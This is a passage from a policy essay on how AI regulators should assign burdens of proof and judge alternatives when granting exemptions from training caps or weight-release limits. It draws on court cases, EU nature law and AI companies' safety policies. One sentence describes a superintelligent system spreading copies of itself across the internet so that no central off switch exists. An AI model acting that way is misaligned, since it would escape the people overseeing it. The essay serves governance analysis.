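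If the authority grants the exemption, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it refuses, the expected loss is *pB*. Granting is at least as good as refusing when

(1 − *p*)*H* ≤ *pB*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *H*/(*H* + *B*).

If a wrongful grant and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, the authority should grant the exemption when *p*, the probability that it is warranted, is at least 0.5. If a wrongful grant is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

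Requiring a 0.99 probability that an exemption is justified is much more demanding than requiring 0.95. Suppose the authority initially thinks an exemption is as likely to be justified as not. To reach 0.95, it needs evidence that is 19 times as probable if the exemption is justified as if it is not. To reach 0.99, it needs evidence that is 99 times as probable.

When the threshold is above 0.5, the developer bears the burden of persuasion, because it loses if the authority thinks the exemption is equally likely to be justified or unjustified. If wrongly refusing an exemption is worse than wrongly granting one, the threshold is below 0.5 and the burden falls on whoever argues for refusal. For example, if *B* is three times *H*, the threshold is 0.25, and the authority should refuse only when it is more than 75% sure that the exemption is unjustified.

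Courts don't usually choose standards of proof this way, but Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) argues that they should pay more attention to consequences. He points out that nobody would choose surgery just because the patient was more likely than not to be ill. A doctor would also consider how much the operation would help a sick patient, how much it would hurt a healthy one, and whether another treatment was available. Kaplow considers the medical comparison fairly close for rules that regulate future conduct, as a decision on an exemption does.

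He also observes that high stakes alone do not justify a strict standard, because multiplying both losses by the same number leaves the balance unchanged. If the hospital-software model could prevent as much harm as it might cause, the threshold would be 0.5 however great the harm. A strict standard requires a reason to think that wrongful grants are worse than wrongful refusals.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

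Irreversible release is one such reason. Suppose a wrongly exempted model does one unit of harm per month, and a wrongly refused model would have prevented one unit per month. If the authority discovers either mistake after three months and corrects it by withdrawing the exemption or granting a new application, *H* and *B* are both 3, and the threshold is 0.5.

Suppose the exemption allowed the developer to publish the weights. The authority cannot recall the copies, so the harm continues until people find another defense. If that takes five years, *H* is 60 while *B* is still 3. The threshold rises to 60/63, or about 0.95, even though the model is no more dangerous in any given month.

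An authority can therefore accept weaker evidence if it grants a narrower exemption. The EU's code of practice lists staged access as an example of a safety measure (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). A provider can withhold the weights at first and give only vetted users access through its own servers, then admit more people as monitoring results come in. The hospital-software developer might get permission to train its model and use it privately, even if its evidence would not be enough to justify publishing the model.

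Private use is not fully reversible either, because a thief could copy the weights. Druzin and colleagues also discuss a superintelligent system that spreads copies of itself across the internet, so that it has no central off switch. Refusing an exemption can also do permanent damage, since granting one later will not help a patient who died because an attacker shut down a hospital's computers.

People disagree deeply about how large these losses are. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also quote the law professor John McGinnis, who says that AI's substantial benefits are certain but that there is no consensus that it poses existential risks. One side might put *H* at twice *B* and the other at a thousand times *B*, which would give thresholds of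 0.67 and 0.999. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends margins of safety and erring on the side of safety.

*B* is also easy to exaggerate. It should include only what the model would add to the next best option. Suppose that *H* is 4 and *B* is 1, so that the threshold is 0.8. If a smaller model can already repair 90% of the flaws, *B* falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 0.98. An alternative should therefore make the authority more cautious even if it isn't good enough to justify rejecting the application by itself.

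Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. As Druzin and colleagues describe his view, regulators facing such a risk need less evidence that harm is probable, and should maintain a large margin of safety at the lowest cost. This is sensible advice for writing a restriction, but harder to apply to exemptions. If the possibility of human extinction makes *H* infinite, the threshold is 1 and no application can succeed. A legislature should set a ratio of *H* to *B* for each type of exemption and write the resulting standard into the statute, so that developers and their opponents do not reargue the risk of extinction in every application.

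### Incentives to investigate

The discussion so far has taken the evidence as given, but the burden of proof also affects who gathers evidence and how much. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier 1997) analyzes the burden of production as a way to save money. In its model, both sides already know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favorable, and the other side never presents anything. To keep costs down, a court should multiply each side's cost of proving its case by the probability that its case is true, and give the burden to the side with the lower result.

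Suppose that 40% of models proposed for exemption are safe enough. A developer can document this for $2 million, whereas the authority would need $10 million to document a danger. The expected cost per model is $0.8 million if the developer has the burden of proof and $6 million if the authority has it. The result may be different when the question is whether an alternative to the model exists. A developer might have to spend $5 million on testing every plausible tool, while a competitor could demonstrate its own for $200,000. If half of all applications for exemption face a real alternative, the expected cost is $2.5 million with the burden on the developer and $0.1 million with the burden on the competitor, so whoever claims that an alternative exists should have to produce it.

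In Hay and Spier's model, if a developer could easily have proved its AI system safe and didn't, the authority can infer that the evidence was unfavorable. With real frontier models, however, the developer may have offered no proof because it never ran the relevant test. The burden of proof then has to make the developer create evidence, a function that Hay and Spier's model leaves out.

Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani studied that problem in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), using drug approval as their main application. A company pays for research step by step to persuade an evaluator to approve its product, and it pays for another test only if the result might change the decision. A stricter standard can therefore produce more research, but if it is too strict, the company gives up and does none. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is expensive enough, society does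 best by leaving the decision to the company. That would be a poor guide for publishing weights, which can't be recalled the way a regulator can take a bad drug off the market.

A developer that decides when to stop testing may stop just after a good result. An authority can prevent this by agreeing on the tests in advance and requiring the developer to report all of them.

Some developers will not apply. Kaplow's work on liability shows that fear of mistaken punishment can discourage useful behavior, and fear of mistaken refusal could do the same here. The authority's records would not show those lost projects. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* includes product launches among the private decisions that need a burden of proof, so companies also face a version of this problem internally.

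Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, putting the burden of proof on the other party has the greatest effect on incentives. This seems to favor developers, and it matters most after the authority has granted an exemption. If the authority suspects that the developer has broken a security condition, the finding suggests that the authority should have to prove it. The finding is less relevant to the application itself, where the dispute is mostly about what a model will be able to do.

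### Does the burden amount to a ban?

Critics object that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a law that requires such proof amounts to a ban. If officials are unwilling to enforce a ban, the critics expect the proof to become a formality. Developers might submit thousands of pages that only a company with a large compliance department could write, or they might prove something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that the model never uses racial slurs.

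A developer seeking an exemption does not have to prove safety with certainty. Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, but acknowledges that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Even a threshold of 0.99 for the probability of safety allows a one-in-a-hundred chance that the authority is wrong. The developer also has to show safety only for the use the exemption covers, which might be 20 vetted engineers using the model on a network with no outside connection.

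A legislature can also spread the proof over several stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers demonstrate safety to regulators before training a model, before releasing its weights and before offering online access to it. It compares this to the licensing of nuclear reactors, whose developers need permission first to build and then to operate. Each stage produces evidence for the next, so the developer would not need to prove before training that the finished model will be safe to publish.

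Some of the proof is also missing because nobody has tried hard to supply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 10% for proof that its deployment safeguards are sufficient. The company accepted that safeguards must prove effective before deployment, but it offered no such proof and its framework had no plans for outside verification.

These replies are less persuasive for a training run far larger than any before it. Tests on the finished Claude Opus 4 did not settle Anthropic's doubts, so a developer is unlikely to meet a 0.99 standard of proof for a much more capable model that does not exist yet. If a wrongful grant is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the authority should refuse such applications, and the legislature should admit that it has passed a ban. If the legislature expects some applications to succeed, it should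 describe, before the law takes effect, at least one realistic application that would pass.

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, as the critics argue, it will often also be impossible to prove that a model is dangerous. Moving the burden of proof to the authority would then amount to a general permission.

### The cost of refusals, small developers and fallible officials

Refusing an exemption can lead to deaths and weaken a country's security. The hospital-software model might prevent attacks that kill patients, and a hostile government might train a similar model first. The error-cost rule counts lives lost through a wrongful refusal as part of *B*, so an applicant can lower the threshold by showing how many attacks its model would probably prevent. The possibility that a hostile government will train a similar model also affects *H*, since a refusal prevents less harm if somebody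 else will cause the same harm anyway. But every developer can say that a rival is close behind, so the authority should ask for evidence about a particular rival and a particular date.

McGinnis would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Small island states heard similar advice about climate change in the early 1990s, when the evidence was weaker than it is now. Druzin and colleagues quote the reply of Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting for evidence is reasonable when people can correct a mistake afterwards, so a long delay in regulating is easier to defend for private testing than for publishing a model's weights.

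Large companies can also afford the tests needed for proof more easily than small ones. This matters less for restrictions on very large training runs, since any developer that can pay for one can probably pay for the tests. It matters more for restrictions on capability or release, because a university team can cheaply modify an existing model and may want to publish the result. A $10 million testing program would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar project but would make a $5 million one unaffordable.

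A lower standard of proof for small developers would be a mistake, because their models can do just as much harm. It would be better to make the evidence cheaper. The authority could run standard tests at public expense and let applicants reuse results from earlier cases. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably run such tests, but its budget is only $15 million. Sexton, who warns against requirements so onerous that they deter responsible competition, wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

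Officials may also refuse exemptions too often. The public will blame them if a disaster follows an exemption, while few people notice the benefits lost through a refusal. If the applicant bears the burden, a timid official can refuse just by saying that the evidence was unconvincing. Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years, sometimes decades, to act, whereas companies release new frontier models within months.

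Politics can also distort decisions. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton argues that it treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, very differently.

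Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but Sexton fears that they could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit would pay them. Moving the burden of proof doesn't solve these problems. A captured authority can let a project through by not looking for evidence if it bears the burden itself, or by accepting weak proof if the developer bears it. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help more, because outsiders could then compare how similar applications were treated. Sexton also recommends that decisions to block or release a model expire after a set time and remain as reversible as possible.

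### Dividing the burden

If a legislature divides the burden, the developer should prove that its project is safe enough, since *H* is largest there, and produce test results showing that the obvious alternatives failed. Anyone who believes another tool would work should then have to name it, and the developer should have to persuade the authority that the named tool is not good enough. Everyone might still overlook an alternative. The authority should prove any later breach of the conditions and any facts that only it knows, such as secret intelligence about a planned theft.

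Suppose the hospital-software developer tests five smaller models and commercial tools on 200 known flaws, and the best of them finds 120. A competitor then reports that several of its small models working together find 170. The developer checks this claim and shows that the 30 flaws they miss include most of those that hospitals consider critical. The authority ends up 80% confident that there is no satisfactory alternative and 98% confident that the model would be safe enough on an isolated network.

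If an authority is 98% confident that a model is safe and 80% confident that it is needed, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that the exemption is justified on both grounds is 0.98 × 0.8, or about 78%. The authority would refuse the exemption if it required 95% confidence in the application as a whole. But most of its doubt is about whether the model is needed, and an unnecessary but safe model does far less damage than an unsafe one.

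Suppose an unsafe run does 20 units of harm, a safe but unnecessary run does 1, and a wrongful refusal does 1. The expected loss from granting the exemption is 0.02 × 20 for an unsafe run plus 0.98 × 0.2 × 1 for a safe but unnecessary one, or about 0.60. The expected loss from wrongly refusing it is 0.98 × 0.8 × 1, or about 0.78. The authority should therefore grant the exemption.

With these numbers, the developer needs to make the authority about 70% confident that there is no satisfactory alternative. This is higher than the ordinary civil standard because even a run that is probably safe carries some risk, which is not worth taking if a satisfactory alternative exists. If the authority were less confident that the run is safe, the developer would need stronger proof that there is no alternative. Below about 95% confidence in safety, no proof about alternatives would be enough.

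Suppose the developer later asks to publish the weights so that every hospital can run the model itself. Attackers could then use the model to find flaws before hospitals repair them, and the authority's confidence that publication is safe falls to 70%. Even if an unsafe release did no more harm than an unsafe private run, the expected loss from the danger would be 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, while refusing could lose at most 1 unit. The authority should therefore refuse, even if the developer has proved beyond doubt that no other tool can do the job.

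## What counts as a satisfactory alternative

Whoever states the purpose of an exemption largely decides whether a satisfactory alternative exists. If a developer asks to train a particular model, the authority has no alternative to consider, but if the same developer asks to repair hospital software, the authority can consider other models, teams of specialists, or replacing the software.

### Stating the purpose

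In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to dam Sugar Creek. The new lake would supply the city and the neighboring Lake of Egypt Water District, which had 15,000 rural customers. The Corps studied only alternatives that would supply both from a single source, and did not consider whether they needed to share one.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this approach in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). It held that the general goal was to supply water to both places, which two sources might do as well as one. Marion could perhaps have connected its treatment plant to an existing pipeline seven miles away, whereas Sugar Creek was twelve miles away. The Corps argued that it had to accept Marion's definition of the project because Marion would be building it. The court replied that an agency should be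 skeptical of self-serving statements from the main beneficiary. It conceded that a single lake might be the best solution, but the Corps had never checked whether it was, so the court ordered the lower court to vacate the permit.

The hospital-software application has the same flaw as Marion's. The developer wants one model to repair the software of hospitals and power grids, but two smaller models might each do one of the jobs. The developer might have a good reason for using one model, for instance that hospitals and grids run much of the same software, but the authority should require it to give that reason. A contract promising a hospital chain one very large model would not be a sufficient reason. The Seventh Circuit considered a possible contract between Marion and the Water District and held that private agreements cannot limit the public interest in the environment.

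The developer could state its purpose at several levels:

| Purpose as stated | What else could serve it |
|---|---|
| Train this model with 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| Use AI to repair hospital software | Existing models, smaller specialized models, several models working together |
| Repair hospital software | All of these, plus human specialists and conventional testing tools |
| Keep hospitals running during cyberattacks | All of these, plus isolated networks, backups and new equipment |
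| Protect human health | Almost any medical spending |

If the stated purpose names the developer's method, every applicant would pass the test, making it useless. Every application would fail if the purpose were as broad as protecting health, since vaccines also do that. A sensible statement of purpose describes the result the beneficiaries care about without naming the method. The authority should use the same statement when it counts the benefits. If the developer claims credit for preventing deaths during cyberattacks, then preventing those deaths is the purpose, and backups that keep a hospital open are a possible alternative.

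Some purposes should not count. A company may want an exemption so that it can own the most capable model in the world. No model under the cap could achieve that, but the legislature already rejected that purpose when it imposed the cap.

### Judicial review after *Seven County*

Courts have since become less willing to question how American agencies frame their choices. *Simmons* arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study alternatives to projects with significant environmental effects but doesn't require them to choose a particular one. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over a railroad in Utah, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges not to micromanage an agency's choice of alternatives if it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness", according to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial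 Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*.

Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) adds that the White House had recently rescinded its NEPA regulations, including some that the *Simmons* court relied on. The *Simmons* court ordered the permit vacated, but Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a flawed review no longer always requires a court to set aside the approval while the agency does more work.

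An agency that copied the applicant's purpose without thinking about it could still lose, since the *Simmons* court ruled against the Corps while claiming to defer to it on everything reasonable. But opponents would find it harder to win after *Seven County*. Even before that decision, courts disagreed about how far an agency may adopt an applicant's goals, and the *Simmons* judges acknowledged that the federal appeals court in Washington had taken the contrary view.

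Courts would probably be just as deferential under an AI law that only required the authority to study alternatives. A legislature that wants courts to enforce the requirement should forbid the authority to grant an exemption when a satisfactory alternative exists. It should also put the purpose test in the statute, because a court can do little to enforce a strict rule about alternatives if the authority may define the purpose so that no alternative satisfies it.

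### How much worse, costlier or later

The leading American case on a prohibition of this kind is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Federal statutes barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary nevertheless approved a six-lane highway that would have destroyed 26 acres of a 342-acre park in Memphis and cut off the zoo from the rest of the park. Opponents wanted the road to go around the park or in a tunnel beneath it.

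The government accepted that the Secretary had little discretion over whether another route was "feasible", which meant possible as a matter of sound engineering. But it argued that "prudent" let the Secretary weigh the park against cost, safety and other factors. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that a route through a park will almost always be cheaper, because the public already owns the land and nobody has to move out, so the statutes would rarely protect a park if ordinary savings were enough. The Secretary could reject the other routes only if they presented truly unusual problems, or if their cost or the disruption to the community reached "extraordinary magnitudes".

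Exceeding a cap on computing may similarly be the easiest way to do a job, since one large general model can replace several specialized ones and some of the people who run them. But a legislature that adopts a cap accepts that some work will cost more, so a developer does not justify an exemption by showing only that the alternative costs 30% more.

European nature law gives cost somewhat more weight. In 2022 the government of Tyrol, in Austria, temporarily authorized the killing of a wolf that had killed about 20 sheep on Alpine pastures (Court of Justice of the EU, *The prohibition of hunting wolves in Austria is valid*, 2024). A Tyrolean court asked the Court of Justice whether fences, dogs and shepherds could be a satisfactory alternative if they were very expensive. In *WWF Österreich* (2024), the Court of Justice answered that the authorities must take cost into account but cannot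 treat it as decisive. They may not reject an alternative at the outset solely because it is expensive, and they must weigh its cost against the ecological harm of killing the animal.

The judges also noted that governments must already plan for the protection of wolves, and that EU programs may help pay for it. Some of the cost of fences and shepherds is therefore part of obeying the law. Hospitals, too, must pay for security whether or not anyone trains a new model, so the authority should count only what the alternative would add to that spending.

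*Overton Park* is the better guide when a legislature has forbidden something because it is very dangerous, such as publishing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks. The European balancing test works better for a training run slightly above a cap, because a cap is a crude measure and may block a harmless project.

An alternative must also meet a minimum level of performance. In the earlier example, several small models working together found 170 of 200 known flaws, but the 30 they missed included most of the critical ones. They would meet a standard of 80%, but not one that required finding every flaw capable of stopping patient care. The second standard is better because it follows from the purpose of the work.

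The authority also has to compare the alternative with what the restricted model would actually achieve. Tyrol's government, for example, admitted at the hearing that its attempt to cull the wolf had failed. An alternative that works fairly well can be better than a prohibited method that works badly in practice, even if the application describes that method as fully effective.

An alternative should count as timely if it will be ready by the date when the restricted model would be ready for use. If the developer needs nine months to train and test that model, a tool that will be ready in eight months meets the time limit.

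It also matters who can get the alternative. Since the purpose is to protect hospitals, a competitor's tool counts as available if hospitals can buy it, even if the competitor refuses to license it to the developer. But a tool that needs ten security engineers is no use to a rural hospital that has none, unless somebody else will run it. An authority should check claims of unavailability itself. In the Marion case, the Corps wrongly assumed that Rend Lake, one of the other water sources, was unavailable, and learned of the mistake only after finishing its main study.

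Finally, an alternative may still breach the restriction, but by less. If 3 × 10^25 operations would be enough for the hospital-software model, the authority should refuse the run of 10^26 even though nothing under the cap can do the work. Under a separate rule in the highway statutes, a project with no other available route still had to include "all possible planning to minimize harm" to the park. The opponents in Memphis argued that this meant at least putting the whole road below ground level.

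### Alternatives to a restricted model

The first alternative to consider is an existing model, which needs no new training run. Whether it counts as satisfactory will depend heavily on how the developer tests it. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much. But a developer seeking an exemption benefits if existing models do badly, so it has a reason to test them lazily. The authority should require the developer to give each existing model the same tools, time and number of attempts that it plans to give the new one.

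A group of small models is a serious alternative to the hospital-software run, since the group found far more flaws than the best single model did. It would still not be a satisfactory alternative if hospitals needed the remaining critical flaws repaired and only that run could find them.

A smaller specialized model might find those flaws. The developer could train one on the code of infusion pumps, patient-record systems and hospital networks, and leave out poetry and chemistry. But a specialized model may still be large. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity product announced on 5 November 2026, whose name suggests that it belongs to a family of large general models. A small model that finds flaws extremely well could also help attackers as much as a large one would, so it could violate a restriction on capability even though it satisfies a cap on training. The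 authority therefore has to check each alternative against the restriction that applies.

Giving access only to vetted users is not a satisfactory alternative to an exemption from a training cap, because the developer still has to train the model before it can admit anyone. It is a much better alternative when the developer later asks to publish the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, already allows trusted users to be exempted from some of the automated filters that block dangerous requests. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to judge such users by how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is. For hospital software, these users could mostly be the companies that write it. If 40 suppliers provide most of the software, they can repair it for thousands of hospitals that never use the model.

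The developer could object that some hospitals use old programs whose makers have gone out of business. A public body could run the model for those hospitals. An authority assessing an existing vetted-access program, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing for finding flaws in important software, should ask how many flaws the users repaired and who could not get access. Finding many flaws doesn't by itself show that vetted access is satisfactory, since a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it.

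An AI company can easily overlook methods that don't use AI. Specialists can review code, and conventional tools can feed a program millions of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. A hospital can disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet or keep backups that let it recover quickly. None of these would find every flaw that the proposed model might find, but some would reduce the harm those flaws could cause. In the wolf case, the Court of Justice of the EU likewise expected the authorities to consider changing the farming practices that led to conflict, as well as other ways to stop a particular wolf.

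The authority should judge alternatives together. For example, a hospital might isolate its most vulnerable machines while specialists repair the flaws that existing models missed. If the authority judged each option separately, it would wrongly conclude that no alternative exists, because a developer could truthfully show that existing models miss critical flaws, that specialists are too slow, and that isolated networks are inconvenient.

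Waiting is also an option if the delay would make the project safer or a better tool is likely to appear. Suppose the new model would prevent one unit of harm a month, and existing tools can prevent 85% of that. Waiting six months would allow 0.9 units of harm that the model would have prevented. If the developer used that time to reduce the risk of theft from 4% to 2%, and a theft would do 60 units of harm, waiting would reduce the expected harm from theft by 1.2 units and be worthwhile. If existing tools could prevent only half the harm, waiting would allow 3 units, and the developer should not have to wait.

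### Doing nothing

The authority should also consider what would happen if nobody did anything new. Doing nothing usually isn't a satisfactory alternative, because it usually fails to achieve the purpose, but considering it shows how important it is to achieve that purpose. The judges in *Simmons* referred to Marion's "putative" water shortages, which suggests that they did not take even the shortage for granted.

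*WWF Österreich* offers a useful test for such claims. Under the EU rule on preventing serious damage, authorities can act before the damage happens if it is highly probable, but they need evidence that it is more than hypothetical and that the protected species would be largely responsible for it. Tyrol had pointed to farmers giving up their farms and a long-term decline in the number of herds. The Court of Justice of the EU did not accept this because it was closer to an abstract risk and could have many causes.

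The hospital-software developer should have to meet a similar test. Records of attacks that exploited flaws like those its model finds would be good evidence, unlike a forecast that cybercrime will cost the world trillions of dollars. Stolen passwords and careless staff cause some of that damage, and the model would fix neither. If most attacks on hospitals begin with a stolen password, leaving software flaws unfixed might do little harm.

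### When a rival will go ahead anyway

An applicant may argue that a refusal would be pointless because another company will train the same model. That argument is about how much harm a refusal would prevent, and an authority should consider it separately from whether there is a satisfactory alternative. Hospitals, for example, might have other good ways to repair their software even if a rival is preparing a dangerous model.

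The two largest American AI companies include a version of the claim in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism. OpenAI promised that before making an adjustment, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

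The clause does not list the evidence that would count as rigorous confirmation. The company decides for itself, and under the framework's general procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, according to AiNews. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it, so the clause may not last.

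Anthropic changed its position more fundamentally in February 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy included a commitment to pause development. Version 3 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet.

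The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that contribute to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then delay until its overall reduction of risk at least matches theirs.

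OpenAI's requirements therefore stay in place if it cannot confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system, but Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply if it cannot establish what its rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgment. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

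Anthropic does require more scrutiny when it relies on comparisons with rivals. If it judges the risk across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and precautions and how this affected its assessment, though it may redact sensitive details. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, normally make the final decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in governing the company, must also approve the risk report. Outside review is mandatory only in certain cases, such as when the trust asks for it. A public authority should not accept these approvals as proof, because everyone who gives them has a role in governing the applicant.

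The best case for accepting the argument about rivals is that refusing an exemption can make things worse. If a reckless company will train the model next month regardless, stopping a careful one may leave only the reckless company's model. The careful company could have used its model to repair hospitals before the attacks began, and it would be perverse to let patients die to enforce a rule that no longer protects them.

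American environmental law supports part of this reasoning. As Perkins Coie notes, *Seven County* reaffirmed that NEPA does not require an agency to analyze effects it has no authority to prevent. An AI authority with no power over a foreign laboratory cannot prevent the harm from that laboratory's model, but it can still prevent the harm from the applicant's model.

A second dangerous model usually adds to the danger. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of being stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 10% with one model and 19% with two. Refusing to exempt the second model therefore removes 9 percentage points of risk, almost as much as refusing to exempt the only one. Refusal would make no difference only if the rival's model would cause all the harm that the applicant's could cause.

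Even then, the rival might also supply the benefits. The earlier threshold of about 95% assumed that a wrongful grant does 20 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1. If there is a 60% chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway, a wrongful grant adds only 8 units on average, and the threshold falls to 8/9, or about 89%. But if the rival would also repair the hospitals' software, a wrongful refusal does only 0.4 units of harm, and the threshold returns to about 95% (8/8.4). The argument helps the applicant only if the rival would do the damage without providing the benefits. A friendly rival that plans to sell the same service to hospitals is closer to a satisfactory alternative.

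The strongest objection to granting exemptions based on rivals' conduct is that every developer can ask for one at once. Suppose two companies would each obey the cap if the other did. Each tells the authority that the other is about to exceed it, both receive exemptions, and the authority has created the race it was trying to prevent. OpenAI has argued that international standards would help to solve collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. These exemptions would undo that benefit.

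If an applicant argues that a rival will soon build a similar model anyway, the authority should reject the argument when the rival is subject to the same restriction, because it can stop that rival too. When the authority can't stop the rival, the applicant should have to show that a particular rival is close behind and explain how an exemption would reduce the harm from the rival's model. A model that fixes security flaws in hospital computer systems before a foreign model can exploit them might qualify, but one that merely keeps the applicant ahead in the market would not. If the evidence shows that the restriction no longer works at all, the legislature should change it for every company instead of letting the authority exempt whichever applies first.

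## When the authority must show that no alternative exists: European nature law

Under the European Union's nature laws, a public authority that grants an exemption must prove that there was no alternative. The applicant, such as a hunter or road builder, may supply most of the facts, but a court can strike down the authority's decision if the proof is inadequate.

Two laws contain the rules. The Birds Directive of 1979 protects every bird species that occurs naturally in the wild in the EU's European territory. The Habitats Directive of 1992 protects natural habitats and many other species. National governments have to write both directives into their own legislation.

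### Three derogation clauses

| Clause | What it lifts | Accepted reasons | Alternatives | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats Directive, Article 16 | The ban on killing or harming strictly protected species | Protecting wildlife; preventing serious damage to property; health, safety and other imperative public interests; research and education; or taking a limited number under strict conditions | No satisfactory alternative | No detriment to keeping the species at a "favorable conservation status" |
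| Birds Directive, Article 9 | The ban on killing or capturing wild birds, or on using methods such as glue | A fixed list, including preventing serious damage to farming or fisheries, and "judicious use" of small numbers | No other satisfactory solution | For judicious use: small numbers, selective capture and strict supervision |
| Habitats Directive, Article 6(4) | The ban on approving projects that would damage a protected site | Imperative reasons of overriding public interest, including social and economic ones | No alternative solutions | Compensation that keeps the network of sites coherent |

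An exemption has to pass every part of the relevant test. If wolves are killing a farmer's sheep, for example, the authority has an accepted reason to let someone shoot them, but must still refuse if fences would solve the problem. California's draft exemption for AI models included an equivalent of only the last column, because it depended only on how dangerous a model was.

Article 6(4) accepts the widest range of reasons for an exemption. The European Commission's *Guidance document on the general system of protection of bird species* (2026) describes it as a way to carry out a harmful project for an overriding public interest. It applies only after a project has failed the ordinary test, under which an authority may approve a project once no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed. Doubt about harm to a site therefore leads the authority to consider whether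 alternatives exist, whereas under Article 16 doubt about harm can be enough to refuse an exemption.

### The Finnish wolf permits

The leading case on Article 16 is *Tapiola* (2019), named after the small association that brought it. *Non-governmental Enforcement of EU Environmental Law* (Epstein and Kantinkoski, 2020) gives a first-hand history of the case, because Sari Kantinkoski helped found the association.

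Finland had lost an earlier case in 2007 because it had sometimes issued permits to shoot wolves to prevent serious damage without checking whether this would work or whether there was an alternative. When it reintroduced a managed hunt in 2015, it used the last ground in Article 16, which lets governments take a limited number of animals and specifies no purpose. The authorities no longer had to show that the hunt was likely to prevent damage. Hunters had to give some justification for wanting a permit, but they didn't need evidence that wolves had caused problems.

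The new management plan aimed to reduce poaching, prevent harm to dogs and make people near wolf territories feel safer, according to Green News' *EU court confirms strict rules to halt killing of endangered species* (2019). Finland argued that only legal hunting would improve attitudes toward wolves and so protect them from illegal hunting. For the 2016 season, the Finnish Wildlife Agency issued 23 permits to kill 46 wolves, and hunters killed 44. Tapiola appealed against all the permits. The appeals against two permits, which covered seven wolves, reached Finland's Supreme Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 16.

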